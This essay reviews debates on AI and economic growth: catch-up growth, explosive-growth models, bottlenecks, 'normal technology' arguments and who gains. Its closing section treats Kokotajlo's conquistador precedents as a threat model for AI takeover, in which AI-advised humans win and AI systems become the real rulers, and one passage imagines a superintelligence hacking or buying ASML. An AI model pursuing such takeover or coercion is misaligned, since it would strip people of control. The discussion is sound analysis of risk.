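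*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) connects this to a huge government effort to translate Western technical knowledge into Japanese. Codified knowledge, meaning written knowledge such as a manual or textbook, helps an engineer only if she can read the language. Translators had begun this work before the Meiji government came to power in 1868, in an office founded to study "barbarian books". They often had to invent the Japanese words they needed.

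The researchers' test relies on Western manuals having been more useful to some industries than to others. If translation made the difference, productivity should have grown faster in the industries with the most to learn, and only after the manuals were translated. Better government or new railways should have helped a much wider range of industries, and their effects need not have started when the translations appeared.

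The results are consistent with the translation explanation. Juhász and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the industries that stood to benefit from Western knowledge, but only after the government had codified as much of that knowledge as had been available in Germany in 1870. They also found that, among other countries and colonies, only those with access to codified technical knowledge shifted towards the same industries.

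This is better evidence than a list of reasons why Japan was special, but it has limits. The industries with the most to learn from books may also have had the most to gain from imported machines and foreign engineers, which arrived in the same decades. The researchers argue only that codification was necessary, not that it was sufficient. Japan also had a self-governing state that was willing to pay for the work.

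An AI system that can explain any manual in any language would spare a country most of the work that Japan's translators did. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that struggles for lack of chemical engineers until an AI fills the gap. The author calls this a reason for hope, but doubts that it can outweigh expensive machines, low wages and unreliable electricity. The history of adoption lags supports that doubt, because many countries where people could read English or French manuals still made little use of the machines for another century.

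### Building an iPhone in the year 1000

Patel mentioned that people often ask what it would take to build an iPhone in the year 1000, and said it was unclear how anyone could do it without recreating most of the technologies in between. A metalworker of that time who had every blueprint would still need very pure silicon. Making it would take furnaces, chemicals and electricity, which in turn require generators, copper wire and good steel. He would also need circuit-printing machines, which themselves contain chips, and a network for the finished phone to join.

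Erdil and Besiroglu make the stronger claim that invention and the build-up of equipment advance together. Patel had suggested that the equipment simply follows once someone has invented the technology. Besiroglu answered that nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel, because people developed it by making panels, learning from them and making better ones. Erdil pointed out that better methods of smelting metal in the late nineteenth century may have been crucial for aircraft, while the basic idea of wings and thrust was not especially hard. He also cited Edison's light bulb, for which Edison tried many filaments before he found one that lasted, and then had to build power stations and run cables to houses because almost nobody had electricity.

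If a donor had given Edison finished designs, Edison could have skipped the work on filaments, but he would still have needed to build power stations. A solar manufacturer in 2005 with the 2025 design could likewise have skipped twenty years of trial and error, but would still have had to build the factory and find suppliers. Catch-up growth shows that countries can also adopt technology without reinventing it. South Korea did not have to rediscover how to make steel. Building still took decades, however, and in the best cases it produced growth of around 9 per cent a year rather than 30.

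A capable donor civilisation could also send engineers and self-copying machines, which would remove much of the shortage of skills and some of the shortage of equipment. Patel put a version of this to his guests, imagining an AI that goes to the desert and builds a city of robot factories, which build more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than an explosion in software alone. He thought the set of industries needed to sustain such a loop could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably larger than one city. Chip-making draws on materials from all over the world, and today's AI learned from data that a whole economy took decades to produce.

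Erdil also distinguished the smallest set of industries that would work from the most efficient one, which is why he expects AI to use existing suppliers. The thought experiment's year 1000 had no such suppliers, but AI would start from the economy of the 2020s, which has many and already makes iPhones. The technological gap it has to close is therefore very different from the metalworker's.

Nobody knows how much a donor that both teaches and builds would speed up the process, because no country has ever had one. Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a capable AI would need to develop a given technology, or what resources it would use.

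AI is also a worse donor than the imagined civilisation in one respect, because it would have to invent its designs, while the civilisation hands over designs it has already built and used. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim has more force when the technology still has to be invented. Erdil thinks the world contains too much detail for anyone to work out by reasoning alone, so inventors have to observe it directly. Clancy adds that many tests take time however intelligent the person running them is. Diseases take time to progress, rockets have to be built and blown up, and an AI may have to learn some jobs as slowly as an apprentice does, because the work produces data only at that rate.

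Besiroglu replied to Clancy that AI could run many tests at once. Instead of launching one rocket, studying the wreckage and launching another a year later, people could launch tens or hundreds of different rockets together. AI might also design more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy called these ideas speculative. They are, but so is his own expectation that the obstacles will remain. Besiroglu's argument is stronger for anything cheap to copy, like a chemical test or a small engine. But running a thousand clinical trials at once would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

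### When the frontier keeps moving

The discussion so far assumes that the donor's technology stays fixed, but in reality it keeps improving. Mali's economy grew but still fell further behind Britain's, because Britain's grew faster.

The rule for catch-up growth can show what happens if AI speeds up the frontier. Suppose growth in the leading economies jumps from 2 to 18 per cent a year, while another country manages 2 per cent on its own plus whatever it absorbs. The gap will then widen until the country absorbs enough to grow at 18 per cent too. That happens when

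ln(gap) = (18% − 2%) ÷ s

The gap settles at about 14 times if s is Japan's 6 per cent, and at about 3,000 times if s is 2 per cent, though reaching the larger gap would take many decades. In both cases the follower eventually grows faster than any country ever has, which is one reason a forecast of very fast growth for everybody can be compatible with a forecast of extreme inequality.

A different model, from Coefficient Giving, gives a less drastic version of the same result. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and growth rises as machines take over more of them. The leading economies automate over 15 years and then grow by 18 per cent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. The author compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France. When the leader starts downhill, a rider thirty seconds back falls further behind in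 distance, even though the gap in time stays the same.

A rough calculation reproduces the main result. By the end of a 25-year window, low- and middle-income countries outside China, home to 5.4 billion people, have lost ten years of extra growth to the delay, at about 16 percentage points a year. Compounded, that leaves their average income at about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The author estimates that each year cut from the delay has a present value of $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

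The dollar figure depends on a long chain of assumptions. The 18 per cent growth rate is for a fully automated economy, in which robots can do nearly all physical work. Experts on AI expected growth of only about 5 per cent a year in 2050 when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a scenario of rapid AI progress. The author concedes that catching up would matter much less if AI automates only mental work, because poorer countries could specialise in physical goods.

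Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought the ten-year delay too optimistic. Many countries never completed the earlier revolutions, and two generations on, much of the world still lacks reliable electricity. The countries that did catch up used low wages to break into export industries, then reinvested what they earned. If AI automates low-wage export work, it may remove the route that South Korea and China took. The author agreed that a fixed delay was probably too optimistic for poor countries. Andersen's point is the more worrying one because it concerns how countries raise s rather than the width of the gap.

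If poor countries can fall further behind, could one country leave everybody else behind? Forethought's essay, also by Tom Davidson, takes up this question. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size. But suppose AGI, including robots that do physical work, lets a country turn output into more labour and labour into more output. Davidson models this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

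Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size affects growth. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so its lead keeps widening. (The formula also reaches infinity on a definite date, which no economy will do, so it can describe only a limited period.)

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else combined, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

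Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection. Followers can buy the leader's products and take them apart instead of discovering each technology themselves. American companies would also want to sell abroad. In Davidson's example, Germans pay for American AI systems to teach German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the new machines would be too. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

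A reader who replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong objected that copying happens at human speed. Even if the leader is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, the reader argued, German engineers will still need months or years to take a new product apart, and by then it will be obsolete. Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too, and that a copier with a finished product to study has a head start over an inventor. In terms of the rule above, the reader expects s to stay constant while growth at the frontier rises sharply, whereas Davidson expects s to rise with it. If both rise by the same factor, the gap does not widen.

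They then realised that the reader had been imagining followers without comparable AI, while Davidson had been imagining followers with AI almost as good as the leader's. Once they agreed to consider a follower six months behind during very rapid progress, Davidson accepted that copying might be too slow. He still thought followers could recover if the burst of software progress ended before the leader had built most of its new factories.

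Suppliers might also slow the leader down. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Davidson suggested that it could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. The reader thought a superintelligence would get round this by hacking ASML, buying it, or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that such firms keep their secrets on offline computers and in their employees' heads, and that starting again from the suppliers would take many months. A few months would decide the race both were describing, so their disagreement is about how quickly an AI could learn what ASML's engineers know.

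A larger economy would not automatically give the leader control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but thought that a large enough economic lead would eventually produce the technology to disarm such countries.

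## Is AI more like imported technology, new workers or an ordinary invention?

Catch-up growth fades as a lagging economy nears the technological frontier. Economists call this a level effect because output makes a one-time move to a higher level, whereas a growth effect makes output grow faster for a long time, perhaps permanently.

People who think of advanced AI as imported technology expect a burst of growth that ends when there is nothing left to copy. People who think of it as a workforce expect growth to continue for as long as someone can build more AI workers. Those who think of it as an ordinary invention, like electricity, expect the growth rate to barely change. Their forecasts of annual economic growth from the same machines can differ by tens of percentage points.

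Comparing AI to new workers gives the highest growth forecasts because a country cannot quickly expand its workforce, even if it is rich. It can order more machines, but it has to wait about twenty years for a new generation of adults. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI able to replace people would remove this limit. In their simplest model, which assumes no new inventions, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs about $15,000 in chips and electricity and the economy invests at least a fifth of what it produces. Western countries have saved that much in the past.

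The $15,000 figure is based on 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If the brain does ten times more than that estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though they expect chips to get cheaper. They also left out robots, and an industrial robot can cost around $100,000.

Inventions would add to the growth. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines should produce about twice as much. If some of the workers do research, they will also produce more ideas, which everybody can use at the same time. The estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the American economy implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. Doubling workers, machines and research effort would then multiply output by about 2.5. The larger economy could pay for still more of all three, so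 each round of growth would come faster than the last.

### What China's boom lacked

When Patel asked whether China's rise was the same kind of growth, Erdil said it was similar in some ways. China built an enormous stock of factories, roads and housing, adopted foreign technology and educated its people. But its workforce did not grow nearly as much, whereas with AI he expects the workforce to multiply too.

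A standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, shows why this matters:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is total factor productivity, meaning output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26 per cent, doubling labour alone raises it by 59 per cent, and doubling both doubles it. A country that adds only capital has to spend twice as much on each further doubling to get the same 26 per cent rise.

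Erdil slightly overstates the contrast. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people left farms for factories and cities, so the supply of workers to the modern part of the economy did grow very quickly. But the supply of rural workers was finite, and China has used up much of it.

Erdil still suggests China in the late 1990s and 2000s as a way to imagine living through growth of 30 per cent a year, although he thinks AI would bring faster change. Besiroglu adds the Industrial Revolution as a comparison because it brought new kinds of goods rather than more of the same crops and houses.

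Erdil and Besiroglu's review also cites China as evidence that explosive growth is feasible. China sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and reached about 15 per cent in its best years, so explosive growth would need only twice China's best rate. But their threshold is for world output, and the world, unlike China, has no outside economies to trade with.

### A hundred million new workers

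In his draft essay, Cunningham imagines 100 million AIs, all in the United States, that double in number every year. The US workforce is about 170 million people. The table applies the formula above to his example, holding capital and productivity fixed.

| | AIs (millions) | Total workforce (millions) | Growth in output | Human wage (start = 100) | Human wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
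| Before | 0 | 170 | – | 100 | 67% |
| On arrival | 100 | 270 | 36% | 86 | 42% |
| One year later | 200 | 370 | 23% | 77 | 31% |
| Two years later | 400 | 570 | 33% | 67 | 20% |
| Three years later | 800 | 970 | 43% | 56 | 12% |

Growth dips after the first year because the second 100 million AIs join a larger workforce than the first did. It then climbs towards 59 per cent a year, the rate produced by doubling all labour, as people become a tiny part of the workforce. Cunningham's draft gives one third for a doubling of labour, which is too low for the formula he uses and makes his case look weaker than it is.

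He adds that capital would also grow, so output would "pretty soon" double every year. That would take longer than he implies. If the capital stock starts at three times annual output, a fifth of output goes into new capital and nothing wears out, annual growth would reach about 50 per cent three years after the AIs arrive and about 80 per cent after eight. Even 50 per cent is far above anything a large economy has achieved.

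The starting number is less certain than the arithmetic, because Cunningham assumes that one high-end chip is worth one worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures roughly support this, since the chip he uses as his unit, Nvidia's H100, does slightly more computation in ordinary use than their central estimate for a brain. With their high estimate, 100 million chips would run only about 16 million workers, and output would rise by 6 per cent when they arrived. But if the number of chips doubled every year, it would make up the difference within three years.

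### Tasks that still need people

Cunningham treats AIs and people as interchangeable, but Clancy, in his debate with Besiroglu, described an economy in which they are not. Inventing something takes many different tasks, from forming a theory to organising a factory, and none can be skipped. Suppose machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly. The people who used to do those tasks can move to the other half, which then gets twice the staff and takes half the time. So invention only doubles in speed, however many machines there are.

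Clancy also uses this to explain why growth stayed at 2 per cent through decades of automation in the twentieth century. If machines take over 1 per cent of tasks each year, each remaining task gets 1 per cent more people. But inventions also get harder to make, and if each task needs 1 per cent more hours every year, the two effects cancel.

Erdil and Besiroglu have a more general model, in which plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure how easily it can do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If people still have to do a share f of all tasks, and machines do the rest at almost no cost, output eventually rises by a factor of

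(1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

At σ = 0 no task can make up for another, as in Clancy's example.

| Share of tasks that still need people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87 for machines and people in the American economy, so they consider the last column cautious. The figures exaggerate the gain, however, because they are based on unlimited machine work on every automated task. They also show the total rise, so the annual growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A sixteenfold rise means growth of 32 per cent a year over ten years, but only 7 per cent a year over forty.

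Clancy thinks history is evidence against AI rapidly accelerating economic growth. Cranes replaced dockworkers, robots replaced people on assembly lines, and electronic computers replaced people who did calculations. In each case people could have built as many machines as they liked, yet growth stayed steady. He also pointed out that the computing power used to train AI had grown about 100-million-fold in a decade without economic growth speeding up.

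Besiroglu replied that each earlier machine automated one small part of production, and that engineers had to redesign the work around it. An AI that can do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once with far less redesign. He also doubted that some convenient set of jobs would always remain for people. The historical record supports Clancy on machines that do one job, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that does nearly every job, because nobody has built one.

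Cunningham answers more briefly that if some task still needs a person, then AGI, by his definition, has not arrived. That is true, but it turns a disagreement about growth into one about when AGI will arrive. Cunningham himself suspects that the economists who stress bottlenecks expect modest growth because they think AGI is decades away.

Which tasks are left to people also matters. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy, food and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. If people always insist on human musicians, the supply of musicians will limit the number of concerts but not the growth of the rest of the economy.

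Restrepo borrows a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of "a country of geniuses in a data center". Restrepo explains why trading with such a country, with each side specialising in what it does comparatively well, would not protect human jobs in bottleneck work. Suppose AIs made everything except bread, and their output doubled every year while human bakers produced the same number of loaves. Bread would get more and more expensive until it paid to have AIs bake too, though people could go on baking.

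Amodei's phrase also suggests a nation of exceptional minds, which Restrepo's argument does not need. (Restrepo has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, which he discloses.)

### Land, law and slow adoption

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that land and energy must eventually stop growth, even with an unlimited workforce, and ask how soon. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before either land or energy ran out, even if nobody learned to use them more efficiently.

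Explosive growth would quickly use up even this much room. If an economy grew at 30 per cent a year and needed land in proportion to its output, it would fill all the habitable land, including farmland, in about 16 years. So these limits allow explosive growth for a time, but not for a century.

Regulation could have an effect sooner. Clancy expects governments to update their rules for AI, but slowly. Cunningham replies that a rule that reduces output by a fixed share would not stop output from doubling, so governments would have to tighten their limits every year while the profit from breaking them grew. Erdil and Besiroglu add that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers in the late eighteenth century. People smuggled machines and blueprints out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up on the bans.

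The British bans are an imperfect precedent because they were meant to keep foreigners from getting a technology, whereas most of Clancy's examples restrict how people use one at home. Domestic restrictions have held back nuclear power for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, since any government that refused it would fall behind its rivals. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but do not rule it out.

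Cunningham also considers slow adoption. He supposes that potential output doubles every year while actual output closes 3.5 per cent of the gap between them each year, a half-life of twenty years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level and actual output has nearly tripled.

This result depends on how Cunningham measures the distance. If the economy instead closes 3.5 per cent of the logarithmic gap, as in the rule for catch-up growth, output is only about 40 per cent higher after five years, though by then it is growing by 12 per cent a year. If firms always used the technology of twenty years before, there would be no effect for twenty years. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection than he allows, at least for the first decade.

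### The case for an ordinary invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean minor.

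They separate four stages that people often treat as one. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Second, companies turn it into products. Third, a person or firm decides to adopt a product. Fourth, use spreads through society. A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. The others depend on how quickly people can change their habits, firms can reorganise and governments can change their laws.

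Those who see AI as an ordinary invention use electricity as their main precedent. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

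Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower change where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because letting them learn by trial and error would have risked crashes.

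They also think full automation keeps moving further away. Once a machine does a job, that job becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, including work that does not exist today. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, Narayanan predicts that for labour "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay in reply, argues that gradual effects do not imply continuity with the past, because something quite new could still begin slowly. This is a fair objection, and the growth models illustrate it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, automating tasks at a constant rate produces slow growth that would look normal for years, then very fast growth near the end, because the last few unautomated tasks had been holding back everything else.

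Electricity, unlike AGI, could not help firms work out how to use it, and this difference matters most for growth. Factory owners needed forty years to adapt to electricity because people had to work out new layouts, test them and train one another. An AI that could do every human job could do that work too, including the job of the consultant who tells a firm how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that much of what a firm knows is unwritten, and that a consultant, human or not, still has to persuade the staff. That reply is convincing for the next several years of adoption, but weaker against Cunningham's thought experiment, in which someone can start a new firm staffed entirely by AIs.

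The figures on adoption support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers spread more slowly, reaching 20 per cent in three years, but they were a large purchase, while chatbots were free to try. Most people used AI only occasionally, so it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one per cent.

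Those figures are now two years old, and the products have changed a great deal since. The economic statistics had changed much less by May 2026. That month, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay. Like Clark, Thompson found nothing unusual in American growth or unemployment, and he noted that employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These statistics look like those of an ordinary invention in its early years, although averages for whole occupations can hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for their first job.

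They are also what Cunningham would expect, because his argument is about what happens after AGI arrives. Today's growth rate therefore can't show which view is right. A better test would be whether firms keep finding new work for people as AI takes over more of the old work, or AI takes over the new work too.

Expert forecasts are closer to the ordinary-invention view. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey summarised by Cunningham, experts considered a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. In it, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can navigate any home. The experts expected this to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow progress. Over 25 years that would make the economy about 45 per cent larger, whereas in Cunningham's example output rises by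 36 per cent as soon as the AIs arrive.

Some of the experts said that AGI could either raise or lower output, so their central forecast was moderate. Cunningham replies that they should then have given a much wider range. Instead, even their pessimistic forecasts were higher under rapid progress than their pessimistic forecasts for the future in general. He has found an inconsistency, but it does not show which part of their forecasts is wrong. The experts may not have taken the scenario literally, as he thinks, or they may doubt that even such capable machines would change the economy quickly.

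People who have built growth models of AI give higher odds of explosive growth, but they also disagree. Davidson put the chance of it happening this century at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 was about even. They warned against putting much confidence in that estimate, because no one has tested the models under such conditions.

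### Who would gain

In Cunningham's example, output rises by 36 per cent when the AIs arrive. Human wages fall by 14 per cent, a figure Cunningham does not calculate himself, because more workers share the same machines. The difference goes to whoever owns the AIs and the capital. Cunningham also expects faster invention. If that raised total factor productivity growth from a typical 1 per cent a year to 20 per cent, it would nearly cancel the fall in wages.

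In Restrepo's more hopeful model, total wages after AGI are never lower than before, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But they would have to outbid the owners of AI for the land and machines they need there. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if anything besides computing power and human skill is scarce. Wages fall in Cunningham's example because capital is scarce.

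The two agree that labour's share of income falls towards zero. In Restrepo's model, no employer will pay a person more than it would cost to have an AI do the same work, so wages stop rising while the economy continues to grow with its computing power. The economy no longer depends on workers, though they may be no poorer than before.

Immigration is the nearest everyday comparison for a sudden increase in workers, and its effects on wages have usually been small. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and about half settled in Miami. David Card's *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990) found that the city's workforce grew by 7 per cent with almost no effect on other people's wages or unemployment. George Borjas later found a sharp fall in wages for men who had not finished high school, and economists still dispute which finding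 is right.

Cunningham's first 100 million AIs would increase the workforce by 59 per cent, and more would follow every year. Immigrants earn wages and spend them locally, which creates work for others, whereas an AI's earnings go to its owner. This makes AI better than immigration for average income but worse for equality. If 100 million human workers arrived in the United States and the stock of capital stayed the same, output per worker would fall by 14 per cent. If 100 million AIs arrived instead, output would rise by 36 per cent without any increase in the number of people, though very few people might receive the gain.

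Oil wealth is a better guide to an economy in which most income comes from something other than work. Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began pumping oil from its seabed in December 2019. Its economy grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022 and by more than 30 per cent in each of the next two years. So a small country can exceed the threshold for explosive growth without AI if foreign companies bring the equipment and foreigners buy the product.

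Much of that growth was not income for Guyanese people. The government's contract lets a group of companies led by ExxonMobil keep up to 75 per cent of the oil revenue to recover their costs. The companies split the rest equally with the government and pay it a 2 per cent royalty, so in the early years the government receives about 14.5 per cent of the revenue. The whole value of the oil still counts towards Guyana's output. A country full of foreign-owned data centres could likewise report very fast growth while most of its people noticed little difference.

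*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), compares income from AI with oil revenue. Governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them, which is part of what economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies that live on income from AI would have equally little reason to educate people, employ them or listen to them.

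Some countries have found oil without being harmed by it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it puts the revenue into a public fund. Guyana has also set up a fund, and in 2024 its government announced a grant of about $480 for every adult citizen. These cases suggest that the result depends heavily on who holds political power when the money arrives. Restrepo's proposals resemble Norway's solution, as he suggests paying a universal income from the gains from AI, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

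But Norway's voters were also its workers, soldiers and civil servants, and oil could not do their jobs. If AI could, people would lose some of the bargaining power that helped Norwegians claim a share of the oil wealth, and the comparison would be too optimistic.

Early industrial Britain shows that wages can lag behind output for a long time even when employers still need people. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent and profits took a growing share of income. Over the next sixty years, wages rose faster than output per worker. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, find earlier gains for workers, so the estimate of how long wages lagged depends partly on whose price and wage figures one trusts.

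Allen attributes the recovery to the build-up of capital. The new factories needed a great deal of investment, and once the country had accumulated enough capital, more machines meant more demand for people to work with them. The recovery therefore depended on machines needing workers. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that when engines replaced muscle, people could move into work that used their brains, and raises the question of where they would go if machines replaced that work too. In the earlier case, a British weaver who lost his trade in 1820 had a hard life, but his grandchildren could become clerks.

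## How did small expeditions defeat large empires?

A common objection to the fear that AI systems could take control is that they would at first hold a tiny share of the world's money, machines and weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo answered this objection in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, by citing three Iberian commanders who overcame much larger opponents within a few years.

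He was arguing against people whose judgement he respected, who claimed that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, a would-be ruler has to start out as strong as China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while.

Kokotajlo replied that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it has a minuscule share of the resources, only slightly better technology and cunning than its opponents, very little knowledge of the place when it arrives, and members who fight among themselves. He concluded that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people think. He did not claim to have proved anything about AI, and he wrote the post after reading little more than Wikipedia.

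### The three conquests

Hernán Cortés reached the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, fewer than twenty horses and a few cannon. In September he fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, whose state had held out against the Aztec Empire for decades. The emperor Moctezuma received him that November in Tenochtitlan, an island capital of perhaps 200,000 people. Cortés later claimed to have taken Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him.

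In the spring of 1520 Cortés marched back to the coast to fight a Spanish army that had come to arrest him. While he was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a festival in Tenochtitlan, and the city's people rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died, and around the end of June the Spaniards fled by night, losing several hundred men. They recovered in Tlaxcala. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. In May 1521 Cortés and his allies besieged the city with 13 small warships they had built for the lake, and it fell in August.

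Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before, and his son Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother Huáscar. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in Cajamarca. Atahualpa came with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed, and the Spaniards ambushed them and seized him. For eight months they used his authority to collect an enormous ransom and keep his armies away, and then they executed him.

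The Spaniards entered the capital, Cuzco, in November 1533 with help from Atahualpa's enemies, and installed Manco, another of Huayna Capac's sons, as a puppet ruler. Manco rebelled in 1536 and destroyed several columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque aimed instead to capture the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, a plan he helped the king of Portugal make in 1506. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in some battles his enemies had more cannon. He took Goa, in India, in 1510 with the help of a local privateer named Timoji, and Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, in 1511.

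Kokotajlo says that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year. Aden guards the entrance to the Red Sea, so his failure let merchants go on shipping spices to Egypt without Portuguese permission. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515, the year he died.

### Who did the fighting

The archaeologist David Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, calls it a "blatant falsehood" that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec Empire. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, knowledge of the country and a safe place to retreat to. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native soldiers at the siege of Tenochtitlan, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. So there were at least 80 native soldiers for every Spaniard, and the two sides may have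 been about equal in number.

Most specialists now roughly share this view of the war. Jason Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests, several of which draw on native-language documents that earlier historians had neglected. In one of them, Stefan Rinke prefers to speak of the conquest of Tenochtitlan, which he treats as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) did much to spread this view, now regrets even his own phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

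Kokotajlo took the allies into account, writing that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy. He imagined a similar route for AI, in which one group of people, advised by AI systems, defeats another, and the AI systems end up as the real rulers.

His three cases refute one version of the claim he opposed, that a conqueror must start with more power than the empire it defeats. Cortés did not start with more power than the Aztec Empire, and neither did Pizarro with the Incas. But by May 1521 Cortés belonged to a coalition that was probably stronger than what remained of the empire. Someone could still argue that a conqueror needs more power at the decisive moment, if its allies' power counts. For AI, this changes the question from how strong a system is to how many people would fight or work on its side.

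The Tlaxcalans expected to share in the victory. Carballo explains that this was reasonable because Mesoamerican empires taxed the states they defeated but mostly left them to run their own politics, religion and trade. Spain was building an empire of direct control, so the alliance turned out to be different from the one the Tlaxcalans thought they had joined. They still did better than most Indigenous peoples. For the rest of the century Spain recognised them as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic", and they went on to fight in Spanish wars from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

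### Weapons and cunning

Horses, steel and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but Kokotajlo did not think they were enough to explain the outcome. He imagined Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it, and going home. He doubted that those warriors would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He therefore guessed that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests in the Caribbean and the Canary Islands.

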